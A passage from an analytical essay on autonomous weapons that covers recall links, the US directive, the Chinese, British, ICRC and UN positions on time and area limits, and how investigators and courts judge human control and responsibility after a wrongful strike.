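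Investigators also noticed that the drones had no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone would not prove that the software chose a target, because a drone without a link could follow a programmed route. The code is stronger evidence, but the interpretation comes from Ukrainian experts. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, told the newspaper that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

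The drone failed to clear a block of flats on the way to its apparent target, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so the incident cannot show whether its software would have recognised a propane tank correctly. A weapon can kill the wrong people by crashing on the way, and error rates for target recognition leave out this risk. If the drone really had no receiver, its lost-contact behaviour began at launch, and its operators could not have recalled it even if they had watched people gather beneath its path.

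Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Ukraine had used such weapons too. He said it had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that quadcopters in autonomous mode had killed Russian soldiers as early as 2024. This seems to conflict with Zhluktenko's statement that people remain involved. Both may be right if Zhluktenko was describing routine use and Fedorov was describing tests and exceptions, but neither gave enough detail to check.

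### The case against recall links

The disadvantages of recall are the main reason to resist China's view that a weapon nobody can terminate is unacceptable. Armed forces have long worried that an enemy could use a recall link against them. Their arguments are clearest in the debate over destroying nuclear missiles after launch.

American test missiles usually carried explosives that an officer could set off by radio if the missile went off course. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US Air Force's nuclear missiles, refused to put these explosives on operational missiles. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, writes that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Power objected that enemy agents with inside knowledge could use any recall mechanism to disable the weapons.

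In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) argued that designers could overcome these dangers. He pointed to a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to make every effort to disarm or destroy a weapon after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Nearly 20 years later, the US government had deployed no means of disarming or destroying a missile in flight.

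Frankel's system would detect a launch, report it to a control centre, let the authorised leaders decide and send a destruct code through satellites. Unlike an ordinary recall, it would also inform the countries concerned. Frankel thought that disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method, but that the country under attack might not believe it had happened. That country would need evidence that the missile was no longer a threat, such as an explosion in space that its own instruments could detect.

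Frankel suggested that a coded message could instead disarm a cruise missile's warhead and send the missile towards an uninhabited place. The missile could also climb to become easier to see, and transmit a signal announcing its change of course. A government that had recalled a munition after a ceasefire might want something similar, because the other side may not believe it on its word alone.

#### Theft and forgery

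Frankel calculated that an enemy would be unlikely to guess the destruct code. A random code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepts only 100 attempts, the chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 43 million. Encrypting each new code with a random key used only once would make an intercepted message useless.

Spies could still steal a code, so Frankel proposed splitting the codes and storing them in separate places so that nobody could take a complete one from a single centre. As a last safeguard, leaders who had irrevocably committed to an attack could send a "disable code" that permanently switched off the destruct mechanism. This would address the fear that the Soviets could destroy an authorised attack, but it would be a poor fit for a searching munition, because nobody could stop the munition if civilians arrived after the code was sent.

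A stolen code for a munition's control link does less harm if the link can only stop an attack than if it can also redirect the munition. A false abort command wastes a munition, while false coordinates could send it against friendly troops or a village. Designers who want both functions can protect them separately and require stronger proof of identity before the munition accepts a new target.

#### Interference and exposure

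Codes do not stop an enemy from blocking the genuine command. Frankel's case is unusual because the country facing an unauthorised nuclear missile wants the destruct command to arrive. On a battlefield, soldiers jam links to protect themselves and may unknowingly block an order that would have spared them.

An army has a strong reason not to make its munitions disarm whenever contact is lost, since the enemy could then defeat them all by blocking their links. This objection to disarming is strongest when a person confirmed the target moments ago, because continuing for a few seconds adds little risk. Disarming a munition with hours of searching ahead has the same military disadvantage, but if it keeps searching without contact, the commander's information can become outdated.

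A transmitter can also reveal its user's location. Frankel dealt with a related problem for cruise missiles, which early-warning satellites cannot easily detect. Each missile would send a radio signal to report its launch, but only after a delay, so that the signal would not reveal the launch position.

Recall needs less transmission than remote piloting, because the munition only has to receive a signal. A drone that sends no signals, like those over Zaporizhzhia, could still carry a receiver, and a headquarters far from the launch crew could transmit the stop command. But nobody would know whether the drone had received it. Some users would also object to the extra parts. Frankel found retired submarine commanders extremely uncomfortable with his proposal, mainly because it might make their missiles more complicated and less reliable.

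#### More willingness to launch

Being able to recall a weapon may also make people more willing to attack. Frankel expected his system to give leaders about 20 more minutes to check a warning after launching their own missiles. He acknowledged the objection that a president might use this to "play chicken", but thought it unrealistic given 40 years of nuclear history.

The commander of the invented munition might be tempted to allow a longer delay because the munition can be recalled. With someone watching and a link that works 60% of the time, the delay could grow from 15.4 to about 37 minutes before the remaining risk exceeded 5%. But if interference then blocked the link and the munition continued, the risk on that mission would be nearly 12%. Commanders should therefore set time limits as if recall were impossible, unless the munition stops when it loses contact.

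## How states write these limits into rules

Most written rules call for some limit on time and area, but they rarely set figures, leaving those to the user. They differ more on what a weapon must do when it reaches a limit, whether somebody must be able to stop it, and whether settings chosen before launch count as human control.

### The US directive

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous weapons that complete their attacks within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

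Suppose the commander intends the invented munition to search 11 square kilometres for six minutes. After six minutes, it must either stop or request the operator's permission to continue. Behind the ridge it cannot contact the operator, so it must stop. A lack of response from the operator therefore never extends the attack.

But the directive sets no maximum. A munition that searches for six hours complies if the commander intends a six-hour search. The clause requires the weapon to match the commander's intention, which only the law of war and the rules of engagement limit. The directive doesn't cap the number of attacks either, though it requires designers to minimise the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

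Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. They review a type of weapon, not each use of it, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision do not need this review.

The directive does not cover mines, so its clause on time and area does not apply to an American mine that waits in a shipping lane for weeks, even though few weapons act on older information.

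The directive binds American commanders without a treaty because it is the department's instruction to its own staff. The department can amend it without asking Congress or another state, so planners have to check which version is in force.

### The ICRC, China and Britain

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the rest. It proposed limits on the types of target, on duration, geographical scope and scale, and on the situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons away from places where civilians are present. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. The ICRC gave no figures, but it said the limits were meant to let a person make a judgement about a specific attack. A six-hour search would be hard to reconcile with that purpose, even if a commander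 intended it.

China took a different route in a working paper for the UN expert group in July 2022. It divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no way to terminate the task once it has begun
- killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
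- an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect

The paper does not specify how many of the five traits make a weapon unacceptable. One cannot be enough, because lethality is one of the five and almost every weapon can kill. If all five are required, almost no weapon is unacceptable, because an army has little use for one that attacks regardless of the target. An acceptable weapon must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. The invented munition fits neither category once it is behind the ridge, since nobody can suspend it, but it doesn't learn and it attacks only what matches its profile. China's wording on termination is strict, but most weapons that cannot be recalled still fall between the two categories.

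Britain's policy of June 2022, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or control through the weapon's settings. The policy accepts settings as a form of control more clearly than most, but it does not state how old the information behind them may be or how large an area they may cover. Article 36 had asked Britain in 2018 to specify its control over force at particular places and times, but the policy does not.

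| Rule | Time and area | Number of attacks | Ending the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | as the commander and operator intend | no cap | the weapon stops or asks if it cannot keep to the limits |
| ICRC position, 2021 | limited, to allow judgement on a specific attack | limited through scale | people can intervene in time |
| Chinese paper, 2022 | no limit | no limit | no way to terminate is one mark of an unacceptable weapon |
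| British policy, 2022 | settings may serve as control | settings may serve as control | real-time supervision is one option |
| UN report, 2023 | limited when necessary | scale limited when necessary | not among the listed measures |
| UN draft, December 2025 | limited, with a defined perimeter | limited | timely deactivation, self-neutralisation or both |

### The UN text up to September 2026

The limits in the UN expert group's 2023 report, which Digital Watch summarises, apply only "when necessary". A state that thinks its weapon needs no limits can read this as allowing it to set none.

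In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS dropped that qualifier and stated the purpose of the limits, which is to help the people responsible for a weapon anticipate and control its effects (part three, paragraph 7B). The draft's limit on the number of attacks is more exact than a limit on "scale", which could mean the size of the warhead or of the whole operation. But the draft still said only that the measures "should" be taken.

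The termination clause was looser. Under it, states should ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. With a working timer, the invented munition would satisfy this clause even though nobody could reach it, but it probably would not satisfy the ICRC's 2021 position.

Another dispute was over when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the Chair's questions to delegations about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He asked whether people could exercise it indirectly in some situations, such as before the weapon selects its target, and which factors should decide the timing. The December draft listed measures but did not resolve these questions.

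In the July 2026 draft, these measures were in paragraph 36. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), they included a responsible chain of command; restrictions on time, space and the number of engagements; a guarantee that only a human can change the mission parameters; and a way to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC urged states to keep all four subparagraphs as detailed as they were. The December list had five clauses, so its separate clause on a perimeter had apparently been removed.

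On 3 September, the day before the Group adopted its report, the Chair presented a revised draft. In the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he splits one measure in two and describes another as essentially the 2023 language, with additions to make it operational. Judging by its place in the list, the second was most likely the clause on targets, time and area. The next clause deals with changes, and he chose the word "material" to describe them because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is probably not much clearer. If a six-minute search ran a minute longer, two officers could easily disagree about whether the change was material.

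### What paragraph 36 requires

The adopted report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 on the meeting page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. States adopted it before publishing it, as Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) noted, so early descriptions came from people who had attended the meeting.

When the Chair presented the report to the committee preparing the review conference, he said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. He said it also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and lists related measures. His summary, as automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not quote the measures.

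The limits on time and area probably survived in some form. The Chair had defended them the day before, and Human Rights Watch's account of the cuts does not mention losing them. On the evening of the adoption, Turkey still referred to 36D as the subparagraph on mission parameters, which matches the order of the list after the Chair's split. This evidence does not establish the exact wording of the limits. A small change, such as the return of "when necessary", could remove much of their effect, so a lawyer should quote the numbered report and not the December draft.

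Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In these accounts, the Chair and Turkey both spoke instead of "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to judgment. Under that wording, a state could argue that a timer or a programmed boundary provides the control, as long as a person provided the judgment beforehand.

### The cuts and the states behind them

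According to Human Rights Watch, the final report leaves out references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrows the relevant law from all international law to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes, but does not say which cuts each wanted. Austria later complained to the preparatory committee about fundamental changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute.

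The Chair deleted a paragraph in the July draft about manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

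Removing reliability and traceability probably does the most damage to limits on delay. A time limit is of little use if the timer is unreliable, and without a record of what a weapon did, nobody can check whether it kept to its limits. The December draft called for states to have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, but it did not call for commanders to record the limits they had set for each use.

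The United States described its concern as technical. On 3 September its delegate said that the draft handled the division between prohibitions and regulations well and was a good basis for further work, but that it still needed to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* says that the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control" in these talks. That position is consistent with the US directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying the level.

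Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law. It told the preparatory committee that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control, and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could bring large advantages in applying humanitarian law. Under this position, states could set very different time limits for their weapons, such as six minutes or six weeks, and all claim to exercise control.

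Turkey joined the consensus but explained its position in a statement recorded in the United Nations transcript. It said that the text creates no new obligations and that the word "must" only repeats duties a state already has under the treaties it has joined. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also said that the Group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey reads paragraph 36D as accepting parameters authorised beforehand, expressly including those for navigation and self-protection. Self-protection matters more, because a drone that strikes a radar to protect itself has carried out an attack.

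### Two more years of talks

Support for negotiating a treaty had grown by the autumn. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign against autonomous weapons, counted 66 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. After the September session the count was 70, a majority of the 128 parties. But the Convention works by consensus, so a single party can block negotiations from starting.

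Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

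The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reports. A binding protocol remains possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Voting for such a call commits a state to much less than accepting a treaty would, which partly explains why the figure is so much higher.

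The mandate goes further than Russia's September request that the Group remain a forum for discussions, but it falls short of what Austria wanted. Austria had warned that another round of deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) stresses that the agreement creates no new restrictions. Until at least 2028, limits on delay will probably come from existing law and national rules.

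The Group still has to choose what kind of rule to write, since both binding treaties and voluntary texts can contain anything from vague standards to exact numbers.

### Fixed numbers

A fixed rule might forbid any autonomous weapon from staying active for more than an hour. Engineers could build the limit into every weapon, inspectors could test it, and a commander under pressure could not interpret it more loosely.

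Two examples with invented figures show its weakness. A mine lies for four weeks in a sea area that a state has declared closed, and explodes under any ship that comes within range. A stray merchant ship comes within range once every 500 days on average, so the risk that the mine hits one is 5.4%. A drone with the speed, sensor and error rate of the invented munition searches for ten minutes over the edge of a town, where there are two lookalikes per square kilometre. It covers nearly 17 square kilometres and meets about 33 lookalikes. If no true target is there, its risk of a wrong attack is 49%. In the town centre, with 100 lookalikes per square kilometre, a wrong attack is almost certain.

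The one-hour rule bans the mine but permits the drone. If negotiators raise the limit to 30 days to permit the mine, the drone would also be allowed to circle until its fuel runs out. They could set separate limits for closed seas and for towns, but the protection would then depend mostly on how the rule defines "closed" and "town". A time limit also can't reflect whether ships are obeying the closure. If ships pass the mine at random, once every ten days on average, the chance that at least one passes within four weeks is 94%.

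An army can also divide a long attack into short ones. If six drones search a town for ten minutes each, one after another, the town is under attack for an hour, even though each drone stays within a ten-minute limit.

Instead of a time limit, negotiators could set a limit on the risk of a wrong attack, for example 5% per launch. That would treat the mine and the drone more sensibly. But users would have to estimate the risk themselves, and governments would have to agree publicly on how many wrong attacks they accept, which few are likely to do.

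Fixed numbers work better for parts of the weapon that behave much the same wherever it is used. The 1996 landmine rules already cap how many self-destruct mechanisms may fail. A similar rule could require that no more than one autonomous weapon in 1,000 stay armed after its time limit. To be 95% confident of this, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. That would be expensive but possible, at least for a timer they can test without flying the weapon.

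### A general standard

Under a general standard, people may use an autonomous weapon only if they can anticipate and limit its effects, and lawyers judge each case on its facts. The standard can permit the mine if the state has warned shipping, watches the area and has good evidence that vessels stay away. It can forbid the drone even though the flight lasts only ten minutes. It also covers weapons not yet invented, which a list of numerical limits would probably miss.

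But the answer depends on estimates made by the side that wants to attack. Suppose the maker claims that its drone attacks only one lookalike in 10,000, when the true figure is one in 50. At the edge of the town, the commander calculates a risk of 0.3% and launches in good faith. The real risk is 49%. If nobody recorded which error rate the commander used, an outsider may never learn why the launch seemed safe.

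States would also apply the standard differently. Austria warned the preparatory committee about a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and Russia wants to let each state choose its own forms of control, which would produce that result. Some variation is reasonable because armies fight in different places with different weapons. But without a common minimum, an army that sets loose limits can always say that its context required them.

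### A standard with recorded limits

A third kind of rule keeps the general standard and also requires the commander to write down specific limits before each use. The commander would have to record what was last observed and when, when the authorisation expires, the boundary of the search area, the maximum number of attacks, the target profile and what the weapon does if it loses contact. Each limit would need a reason, and the crew would have to program the weapon to match the record.

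For the drone over the town, the commander would record ten minutes, 17 square kilometres, 33 expected lookalikes, and the error rate with its source. A legal adviser could then see before launch if the error rate came from a brochure. With a tested rate of 2%, the record would show a 49% risk of mistaking at least one lookalike for a target, and few commanders would want to sign it.

For the mine, the record would include the four-week period, the coordinates, the date of the warning to shipping and the assumption of one stray ship in 500 days. It would also have to include who checks that assumption and how often. A weekly patrol would be too slow if the warning failed, because with a ship passing every ten days the risk reaches 50% within a week. The state would need a guard ship or constant radar coverage, and a way to switch the mine off. If it could provide neither, the record would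 show that nobody could act on a change.

Keeping records takes time. In the invented mission, five minutes of paperwork cut the permitted search by more than three-quarters. Staff can prepare most of the form in advance and fill in the observation and the limits at the end, but this makes copying more likely. Requiring a reason for each limit discourages copying but cannot prevent it.

Secrecy is a weaker objection. In its statement, Turkey opposes any duty to share source code or training data, but a record of limits contains neither, and a state could keep it within its own armed forces. Russia might still object, because a duty to keep records prescribes one method of control. The United States would have less reason to object, since its directive already calls for weapons to stay within the time and area the commander intends, and recording those limits would be a small further step.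 Both governments could adopt the practice nationally without waiting for the Group.

A rule that required only a written record would allow a commander to write down a risk of 49% and launch. The general standard therefore has to remain in force alongside the record, together with fixed numbers for the reliability of timers and other safety mechanisms. In towns, a ban on letting a weapon search for its own targets would probably protect civilians better than any of these three measures, because there is hardly any search time for a commander to record. With these figures, the drone would exceed a 5% risk after about 46 seconds at the edge of the town and in less than a second in the centre.

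## Judging afterwards whether a launch was under human control

If the hypothetical munition destroys a lorry and kills the farmer driving it, an investigator has to decide whether anyone controlled the force it used. The investigator cannot tell from the death alone, because the outcome of a launch does not reliably show how careful the launch was.

Under the limits worked out earlier, about 11 in every 1,000 launches into an area with no true target would end in a wrong attack, compared with about 450 under a careless six-hour limit. A wrong attack is therefore some evidence of a careless launch, but not proof. The other 550 or so careless launches would harm nobody, so an army that investigated only deaths would miss more than half of them.

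The investigator has to work out what the commander knew at launch and what they could have learned with feasible effort. The failure to film the lorry counts against the launch if the lorry was standing in a field that the drone could easily have filmed, but not if the farmer drove it out of a barn two minutes after the drone had passed.

### Whether the weapon responded to the right reasons

Philosophers have tried to define the human control that an investigator looks for. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. They adapted both from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

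Tracking requires a system, including the people and procedures around the weapon, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A method of checking for children at a target meets this test if it would detect them when they are present and would not report them when they are absent.

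The investigator must ask what the munition would have done if the facts had been different, as well as what it did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It answered correctly until it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. Similarly, a munition can hit the right vehicle even though nothing would have stopped it from hitting the wrong one.

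Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, add that reasons can be near to an action or far from it. A driver's near reason for turning the wheel is to leave the motorway. Farther reasons are to get home and to arrive safely, and the traffic laws are farther still. They apply this to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The car responded to the driver's near reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But it did not respond to his farther reason of arriving alive, because it was not designed to slow down and stop when he ignored its warnings.

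For the invented munition, the near reason is to attack an object that matches the target profile. The farther reasons are to destroy the vehicles the drone filmed, to spare civilians and to stop attacking if the war ends. As time passes, the munition can continue to attack only objects that match the profile, even as those attacks serve the farther reasons less and less. A timer that ends the search when the authorisation expires has the same function as slowing down and stopping would have had for the Tesla.

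Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not think delay changes their scale. They imagine a vehicle on Mars that steers away from a crater about 14 minutes after somebody on Earth decides it should. The delay does not change the order of the reasons, but the example is easy because the crater stays where it is. The same delay weakens tracking when the obstacle is a lorry that can move in the meantime.

A better sensor can improve tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers can also change the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. Soldiers do something similar for the munition when they close the only road into the search area.

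Philosophers disagree about which reasons a weapon must track to be under human control. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is to blame. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, those that actually count for or against an action. On that view, a munition that carries out an unlawful plan as intended is not under meaningful human control. An investigator can blame the commander on either view, but should state which one the review uses, because "under control" would otherwise sound like approval.

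### Whether someone understood the weapon and answered for it

Tracing requires that at least one person who designed or used the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the system.

The person responsible for a strike need not be present when it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the claim that somebody must always decide shortly before each attack. They also doubt that following official targeting procedures is enough for human control, because a commander can follow them without understanding the weapon.

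They describe a case in which nobody meets both tests, although everyone means well. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it.

A long delay can create the same gap within one headquarters. For example, the commander who launched a six-hour search might go off duty after four hours. The new commander would know who is in charge but not what the drone had filmed. The first commander, who does know, would believe that someone else is now responsible.

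Delay also means the responsible person has to understand more. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, lists what a general should consider before using such a weapon. His list, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reproduce, includes the possible presence of civilians, whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A general can answer these questions for a six-minute search from what the drone has just shown, but for a six-hour search the answers also have to hold during the morning traffic and the midday market.

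### When control is spread across many people

Under both conditions, the relevant person can be someone other than the operator. Merel Ekelhof goes further, arguing that armed forces already spread control across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets. Her ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

Her example is an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Other people have identified the target, estimated the civilian harm, checked the law and recommended the bomb. The pilot flies to the release area with the coordinates loaded, and a computer suggests when to press the switch. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. The pilot makes no legal assessment and probably never sees the compound.

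An investigator who asked only whether the pilot exercised meaningful control might conclude that he or she did not, even if the attack was well planned. Ekelhof would ask instead how the military organisation ensures control over its critical decisions. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes a similar point about an imaginary strike that kills six noncombatants, and extends the inquiry to the developers and the planner who allowed the weapon into the area.

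This describes military practice well, but it can leave nobody feeling responsible when something goes wrong. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025), the lawyer Marta Bo quotes research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens in ordinary air strikes. The person who estimated the casualties may feel that the commander wanted a low figure, while the commander may believe that the estimate was sound. Everyone can blame the intelligence for the deaths.

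The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was nearest. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator absorbs the blame for failures of the wider system. Bo points to studies of aviation accidents in which investigators kept focusing on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

An army can divide the work and still have people who answer for the result. In the invented mission, an analyst would answer for what the drone showed, an engineer for the tested error rate, and the commander for using both to set limits and for ordering the launch. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which set out a commander's instructions before deployment. A directive would help an investigator only if the commander understood it. Tracing usefully corrects Ekelhof's account here, because many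 people can each have partial knowledge without any one of them understanding the risk.

### The records an investigator needs

The munition destroys itself in the strike and can't transmit from behind the ridge, so much of the evidence about whether the launch was under human control must already exist at the launch site.

| Record | What an investigator cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Time and content of the last observation | how old the information was, and which facts anybody had checked |
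| Reasons for each limit | whether the limit came from conditions on the ground or from habit |
| Link status throughout the flight | whether anyone could have stopped the attack |
| The weapon's log | what the munition detected, and whether it kept to its settings |
| Renewals | whether the authorisation was still valid, and who extended it on what information |
| Attempts at recall | whether anyone noticed a change, and whether the decision or the link then failed |

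A missing record limits what the army can claim, though it does not prove wrongdoing. Without the link status, for instance, the army cannot say that recall was impossible, and without the log it cannot say whether the software was at fault. The crew should keep a copy of the settings it loaded, since these at least show what the munition was supposed to do.

Even a complete log can record the wrong position if the weapon's satellite signal was spoofed. Comparing the logged position with the location of the wreckage would reveal the error. If the wreckage is intact enough, investigators may also be able to read the weapon's software, as they did at Zaporizhzhia.

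In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) found no universal guidelines for how states should investigate possible violations. Some armed forces automatically assess every use of force, which would also reveal careless launches that harmed nobody. Others wait for an allegation. Critics say that internal investigations often lack recordings, favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident separately. Treating incidents separately is a particular problem if 50 munitions share one flaw, because each inquiry could miss the common cause.

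### A state of mind at launch and a death afterwards

To convict someone, a criminal court must establish that the person did something the law prohibits and had the required state of mind. A bad decision alone is not enough. If nobody can recall a munition, the court must consider the commander's state of mind at launch, when the farmer may not yet have started his lorry.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge". According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the Court's case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga reaffirmed the strict reading of this requirement, which excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. *Dolus eventualis* is a continental European legal term for foreseeing a harmful result and accepting that it may happen.

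Additional Protocol I instead requires the attacker to have acted "wilfully". Bo and colleagues report that the ICRC and international tribunals take this to include recklessness but not negligence. The same launch could therefore be judged differently under the two treaties.

| The commander's state of mind at launch | "Wilfully" in Protocol I | Article 30, read strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the munition to hit civilians | covered | covered |
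| Was practically certain that it would | covered | covered |
| Foresaw the risk and accepted it without justification | covered | not covered |
| Should have foreseen the risk but did not | not covered | not covered |

Lawyers dispute whether Article 30 determines the state of mind required for the crime of attacking civilians, because the article on that crime has its own word, "intentionally", which may or may not mean the same as Article 30's standard. Bo has examined whether *dolus eventualis* could be enough for indiscriminate attacks on civilians. But the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of her article, says that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines choose targets together. Working with such systems affects what people perceive and foresee, so they may never form the state of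 mind that the standard requires.

The two treaties also differ on whether an attack must cause harm. Directing an attack against civilians is a crime under the Rome Statute even if nobody dies, but under the Protocol the attack must cause death or serious injury, so a prosecutor has to prove what caused it. Bo and colleagues expect this to be harder with autonomous weapons, because it may be unclear how the weapon reached its decision. A prosecutor relying on the Protocol would therefore find it easier to prove the commander's state of mind but harder to prove causation.

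If the link to the munition works, prosecutors can examine the crew's state of mind after launch as well as the commander's at launch. Suppose an observer reports the farmer's lorry, which the commander did not know about at launch, and the crew could recall the munition but decides not to. The law is unsettled on whether failing to stop the attack is then a war crime. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act, and Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that liability for such failures seems limited to crimes that require a result. A court could not consider the question without the records of link status and recall.

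Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, though it can help prove intent. A commander who never considered the farmer may therefore have broken the law of war without committing a war crime.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller does not think this problem is unique to autonomous weapons. A soldier who fires at a civilian vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime either. Heller thinks critics should worry only if autonomous weapons leave more deaths unpunished than soldiers do now. Bo agrees that the gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable, because the word "mistake" can conceal failures that an organisation keeps repeating. Courts should not convict people for honest mistakes, but an army that keeps launching on old information is at fault for the mistakes that result. When Bo wrote in 2025, she knew of no prosecution for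 a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, so these arguments remain untested in court.

### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible for breaches of international humanitarian law by its soldiers and other agents, including failures to take feasible precautions, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. To find the state responsible, an investigator does not have to prove that one person intended the farmer's death.

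This route suits an attack in which several people each made a small mistake. But Bo and colleagues point out that states disagree about what the law requires of people who use autonomous weapons, so it may be unclear whether an unintended death resulted from a breach. It can also be hard to establish which agent breached which duty, and outside investigators usually depend on the state to hand over its records.

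The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed rules on "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm from autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises her argument that such rules are necessary because no individual acts with the required intent. If the rules did not depend on fault, the farmer's family could receive compensation without proving how anyone had set the munition's limits. However, the payment would not establish whether anyone had controlled the weapon.

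### The same wrong attack after two launches

Two commanders each launch the invented munition as soon as the drone reports from its second pass. Each sets a search area of 11 square kilometres, and each munition loses contact behind the ridge. Twelve minutes after launch and three minutes into the search, each munition attacks a former army lorry of the model it was searching for, which a farmer has just driven out of a barn.

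The first commander set the authorisation to expire after 15.4 minutes. The record includes the rate of change in earlier footage, the 5% tolerance, the flight time and the tested error rate. It also shows that staff asked about former army lorries in civilian hands and found no reports of any nearby.

The second commander set it to expire after six hours. The only reason on the form is that the battery lasts that long.

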